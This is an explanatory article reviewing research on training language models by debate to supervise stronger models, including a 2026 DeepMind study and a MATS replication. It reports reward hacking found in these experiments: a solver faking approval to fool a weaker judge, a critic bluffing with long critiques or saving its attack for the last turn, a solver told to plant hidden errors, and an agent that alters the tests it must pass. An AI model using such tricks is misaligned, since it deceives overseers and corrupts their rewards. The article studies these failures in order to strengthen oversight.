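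The exchanges are also too short for much obfuscation. In QuALITY, a single quotation can often show that an answer is false, and a 900-word limit leaves no room for the long arguments that honest debaters lost to in 2020.

The largest gap between the theory and these experiments is that the models were told to debate, not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Their models had been trained to be helpful and honest, then told to defend a false answer. Training to win might teach honest debaters to find better evidence, but it might also teach dishonest ones tricks that no prompt would bring out. Michael and colleagues raise the same worry about their human debaters, who may have missed a winning strategy for the dishonest side or given up too easily.

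Even the judge's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how training would affect a model, because it doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, a distinction Buhl and colleagues draw. A judge who is right only 60% of the time can still improve a model if the mistakes are random, while one who is right 95% of the time can make it worse if the mistakes follow a pattern. Arcadia Alignment makes the point about random mistakes when explaining why it measured the proposer's accuracy instead of the judge's.

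These experiments can still show, before training starts, whether a judge's verdicts contain useful information, and comparing formats this way takes far fewer resources than training a model on each one. Kenton and colleagues regarded their study as this kind of preliminary check. They said the most immediate next step was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, and they hoped that both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' own skill at the task would rise during training.

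## Experiments that train models by debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant debate to supply the rewards for training, so the decisive test is to train models with it. Experiments with prompted debaters show how a judge handles the arguments that models already write, but training makes winning arguments more common. If one argument in ten thousand exploits a weakness in the judge, prompting will probably miss it, while training can find it and teach the model to use it regularly.

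RLAIF has the same weakness, because the judge that supplies the reward is a model with flaws. In a blog post about their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues argue that developers will come to depend on such judges anyway. No program can score the quality of writing or research, and an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read in time. They expect today's models to supply the rewards for the next generation. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The study tests whether an opponent can prevent it.

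### Early training with assigned answers

Anthropic published the first attempt to train models by debate in 2023, using Claude 2 and stories from the QuALITY dataset, which the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one speech for an assigned answer without seeing the other speech, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. The researchers rewarded each speech according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time.

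On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that had the same training but never saw the speeches stayed at about 67%. However, the gain came from training the judge. For any given version of the judge, more skilful debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts, as they must if debate is to keep working as models improve.

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) at New York University found a small effect of this kind in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the same stories. The model first imitated transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Then, at each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate from each. Training made the model more likely to write whichever speech left the judge more confident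 in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions, although the debaters had not been rewarded for the judge's accuracy. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants increasingly repeated themselves. Skill at debating also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o. Skill at consultancy carried over much less, apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

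Rebuttal, which the 2018 proposal relies on, contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 68% of consultancies with a single consultant. When two consultants argued opposite sides to the same judge without seeing each other's speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge seeing both sides argued. The judge was as accurate in debates with one speech per debater, which leave no chance to reply, as in debates with two.

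Both experiments assigned the answers, so the debaters could not learn to choose better ones. Julian Michael, a co-author at New York University, described that learning as the missing step in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers had shown that the supervisor could become more accurate, but the aim was to train models that are more accurate themselves. He expected training such models to take the kind of investment that developers had made in RLHF.

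### One model in two roles

In DeepMind's 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. By itself, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

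Each round of the game has four steps:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour. Bob receives 1 − *r*.

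If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so training in either role changes the weights they share. Alice chooses its own answer, so it can increase its reward by solving more problems correctly.

The researchers compared debate with two forms of training without Bob. In the baseline, an ordinary form of RLAIF, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, a program replaced the judge and rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which gave a rough ceiling on what the model could learn from these problems. In debate and the baseline, the researchers used the known answers only for measurement, because debate is meant for tasks whose answers nobody knows.

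After training, DeepMind keeps only Alice's first response. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a highly motivated lawyer who argues his case regardless of the facts. Bob may lie, and they would still consider the game to be working if Alice's solutions were correct.

To track reward hacking, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

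MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct answers that it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct scores 0.

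An invented example shows why reward alone is misleading. Suppose Alice solves 73 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of her correct answers and 9 of the 27 wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.79 and the MCC is 0.68. If she learns to make her wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 72 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Her reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.22, although she still solves only 73 problems.

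### Rising reward and falling accuracy

In baseline training, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With debate, the verdicts' agreement with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached a slightly higher level and stayed there.

| Training | Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
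|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Weaker model as judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | The same judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Ceiling | Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate scored 2.1 points above the baseline, recovering about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and the ceiling. This percentage makes a small gain look large, and it depends on a ceiling that comes from a single run. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects them all.

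Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate stayed at its peak accuracy as training continued. The table compares each method at its peak, which the researchers could identify because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see the baseline's reward rising and have no reason to stop training before accuracy fell.

One of the published transcripts shows how the baseline earned reward for a wrong answer. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, counted the possible combinations of letters 1 to 7 still on the pile, and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or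 it may arrive after some of the others are done. Allowing for this gives 704. Alice repeatedly asserted that her solution was right, sometimes writing as if other participants had already approved it. The judge retraced her steps, accepted the assumption and ruled in her favour.

Such imitation approval appeared in about 90% of the baseline's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not develop the same habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

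A transcript from late in the debate training shows the critic, Bob, catching a real error, as intended. Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86. In under 100 words, Bob pointed out that no positive numbers produce that value, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge rejected Alice's answer.

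This is better evidence of reward hacking than the disputed 2024 experiment on RLHF. Chandna and colleagues found that the earlier experiment used stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model could learn little from those examples except how to be persuasive. DeepMind's model could learn to answer correctly, as the ceiling shows, and even in the baseline it did so for a while before the hacking took over.

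Training on a fifth of the problems suggested why hacking takes over. The model did much better on the problems it trained on than on new ones when its reward came from known answers, but the gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. A way of convincing the judge can work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method may work on only a few. Kenton and colleagues infer that a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could disproportionately affect the model's behaviour on the others.

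The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from Bob's critiques. To keep training with two players stable, DeepMind reduced the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Alice therefore changed more slowly, which might also have delayed her discovery of the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what slower training would have done without a critic.

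Some of the failed alternatives suggest that the critic matters. In preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline when the critic did not learn, or when the judge could declare a draw. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and so did making Alice write short, numbered steps. The result with the unchanging critic differs from the earlier experiment that imitated training by selection, in which picking the critic's best critique made no detectable difference. That experiment put much less pressure on the judge, which may explain the disagreement, but DeepMind's result is also only preliminary.

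### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The baseline began to fool the judge even sooner. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply helped more, raising her validation accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the normal judge.

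In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had made no difference, much as extra rounds had not helped in DeepMind's 2024 study. A judge that can already check a solution with one critique may not benefit from a longer exchange. This fits the hope that debate can make up for a judge's weakness, but Bob relied heavily on bluffing and made false claims about what Alice or the problem had said, and Alice answered with more forceful language. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics after her reply, and the researchers call the result a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

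They also tested what happens when the instructions conflict with the reward. They told Alice to solve each problem privately, then plant a subtle error that changed the final answer and hide it from the judge. At first she complied, though she sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly. Her accuracy peaked at about the usual level for each method, and debate again kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer than the baseline did.

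In a further run with the weakened judge, the researchers told Bob to mislead as well, by defending Alice's wrong answers and attacking her correct ones. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary Bob. The researchers suggest that Alice could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test. A model that follows an instruction to mislead can stop once misleading is no longer rewarded, but one that had learned to mislead during earlier training, or that withheld its best arguments to avoid changing, might not respond the same way.

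### A critic that wins by fooling the judge

Debate worked only after DeepMind limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

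The researchers now think that fooling the judge is the default outcome of training with debate unless the designers restrict the players. This is partly because Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes his critique and can adapt to it, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique. This order pushes her to be very clear and complete, which is useful, but it also gives Bob an advantage whether or not he is right.

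The reward makes this worse because Bob receives it for every rejection, even of a correct answer. His standard instructions told him that his main duty was to the truth and that he should confirm a solution if he found nothing materially wrong. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he argued like a Bob told to make the strongest case against Alice. He still pointed out steps that she had skipped, but he also raised trivial ambiguities and emphatically demanded a verdict in his favour.

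A word limit restrains this behaviour but doesn't remove the incentive for it. It may also prevent Bob from fully explaining a subtle error. In the physics debates of 2020, honest arguments ran to dozens of claims before they were half finished, and 150 words would not be enough to untangle a dishonest argument of that size. The limit keeps the game balanced on competition problems, but it could make debate less useful on the long tasks it was designed for.

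In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, using the known answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, and he did it well, so his difficulty wasn't an inability to recognise mistakes. He improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's responses may have been too noisy to learn from, or it may rarely have changed its verdict.

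This second task is harder than Bob's usual role in one respect, since he has to support Alice when she is right as well as refute her when she is wrong. It still points to a limit on what a better critic can achieve, because a model can know that an answer is wrong and be unable to convince a weaker judge.

To test whether the two players had stopped improving, the researchers also paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, after which neither made consistent progress. The players did not keep cycling through strategies that beat one another. Buhl and colleagues want this kind of evidence of convergence for a safety case, but it doesn't show that the players came close to the best possible play. Alice's accuracy levelled off below the ceiling, and the researchers don't know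 why.

Mathematics was also a favourable subject for testing debate, because a judge can repeat a calculation to check it or to expose a false critique of it. Judges can't check matters of taste or values this way, and Kenton and colleagues expect that telling a persuasive argument from a sound one may be much harder there. To study such tasks, they suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful judge, not involved in the training, in place of known answers.

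Their main safety hope is that accurate rewards will prevent misbehaviour from spreading. In their example, a coding agent earns reward by altering the tests its program must pass, and after enough of these rewards it learns to cut corners in general. A critic could alert the judge to the tampering. In the 2026 study, debate made some undeserved rewards less common, which supports the first part of this reasoning. The study did not measure whether the trained model was less inclined to deceive or cheat on other tasks.

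### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

At about the same time, a team in the MATS training programme ran a similar experiment, with a different mix of results. The team trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while keeping the judge fixed. It compared this method with training a single player and with using known answers as the reward. With a weak judge, accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracies of those two methods, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge into rejecting correct solutions.

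| | DeepMind | MATS team |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained Qwen model |
| Problems | Competition problems that left room to improve | Harder part of MATH, which the Qwen model had largely mastered |
| Limit on private reasoning | None comparable | 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words |
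| Solver's accuracy with debate | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts with debate | Stable for most of training | Became less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and recognise wrong solutions, so it had little left to learn as either solver or critic. They think this is why the MATS team limited how long the model could reason. The limit made the starting model artificially weak, so some of the rise in accuracy might come from learning to work within it.

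The length of the critiques probably matters too. DeepMind's critic also dominated the game when it could write at length. The critic had the last word in both versions of the MATS game. In the longer version, it learned to agree with the solver at first and attack only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer, and the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, accuracy fell more slowly and by less, but debate was no better than training without a critic because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly.

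The training method may explain why the solver kept improving even as the judge got worse. The MATS team had the model attempt each problem eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above average. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still more than three times as likely to be accepted, so training still favours correct solutions even though almost all attempts are rejected.

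In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and his co-authors draw a related distinction between two kinds of judge error. Accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. DeepMind's baseline suffered from the first kind and the MATS debates from the second. But if a judge becomes too harsh, its verdicts must at some point barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. DeepMind's runs with unlimited critiques, in which accuracy collapsed, may have passed that point.

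The MATS results are preliminary. The plotted runs used one random seed, and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the single player. The team also hadn't compared its trained critic with one that did not learn. It is considering heavily penalizing critiques that the solver can show to be baseless, and having both players write their final statements at the same time. It doesn't know whether these changes would make the game robust or only remove one trick at a time.

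### How the tested game differs from the 2023 protocols

Neither of these 2026 experiments used the protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved correct. The most similar of those protocols is cross-examination, in which Bob can only point to a step in Alice's work. Picking one step out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so Bob can't use length, tone or emphasis to influence anyone.

DeepMind's judge reads the whole solution and the whole critique, then decides which side to believe. The debate never narrows to one step, so the judge's work grows with the length of the solution. Only Alice's final answer counts, whereas a single false step would lose her the 2023 game. Once Bob has found a real flaw, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is correct despite it, and may have to solve the problem from the beginning. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of the advantage debate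 should have in theory.

In the 2023 plan, a model also replaces the human raters, so training requires no human answers. People design the rules, audit the results and revise the game. This is much cheaper, but the theorems assume an oracle that is right by definition. They don't cover a judge that makes mistakes, which both players can learn to exploit.

The two designs differ most in what happens after training. The 2023 plan relied on Bob to warn users of flaws. The 2026 version of Bob could not do this, because by the end of training it objected to almost everything. DeepMind instead discards Bob and relies on what Alice has learned. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could still run a full debate occasionally to catch bad behaviour, if they have already trained the models in a way that discourages collusion.

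In 2026 another group used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate, a game closer to the theory, and found that the theory's assumptions broke down. Those assumptions include that each player can find a nearly best reply to the other and that the model's rewards accurately reflect the game's incentives. The group concluded that ordinary training methods may not produce honest models even when honesty is the best strategy in the game.
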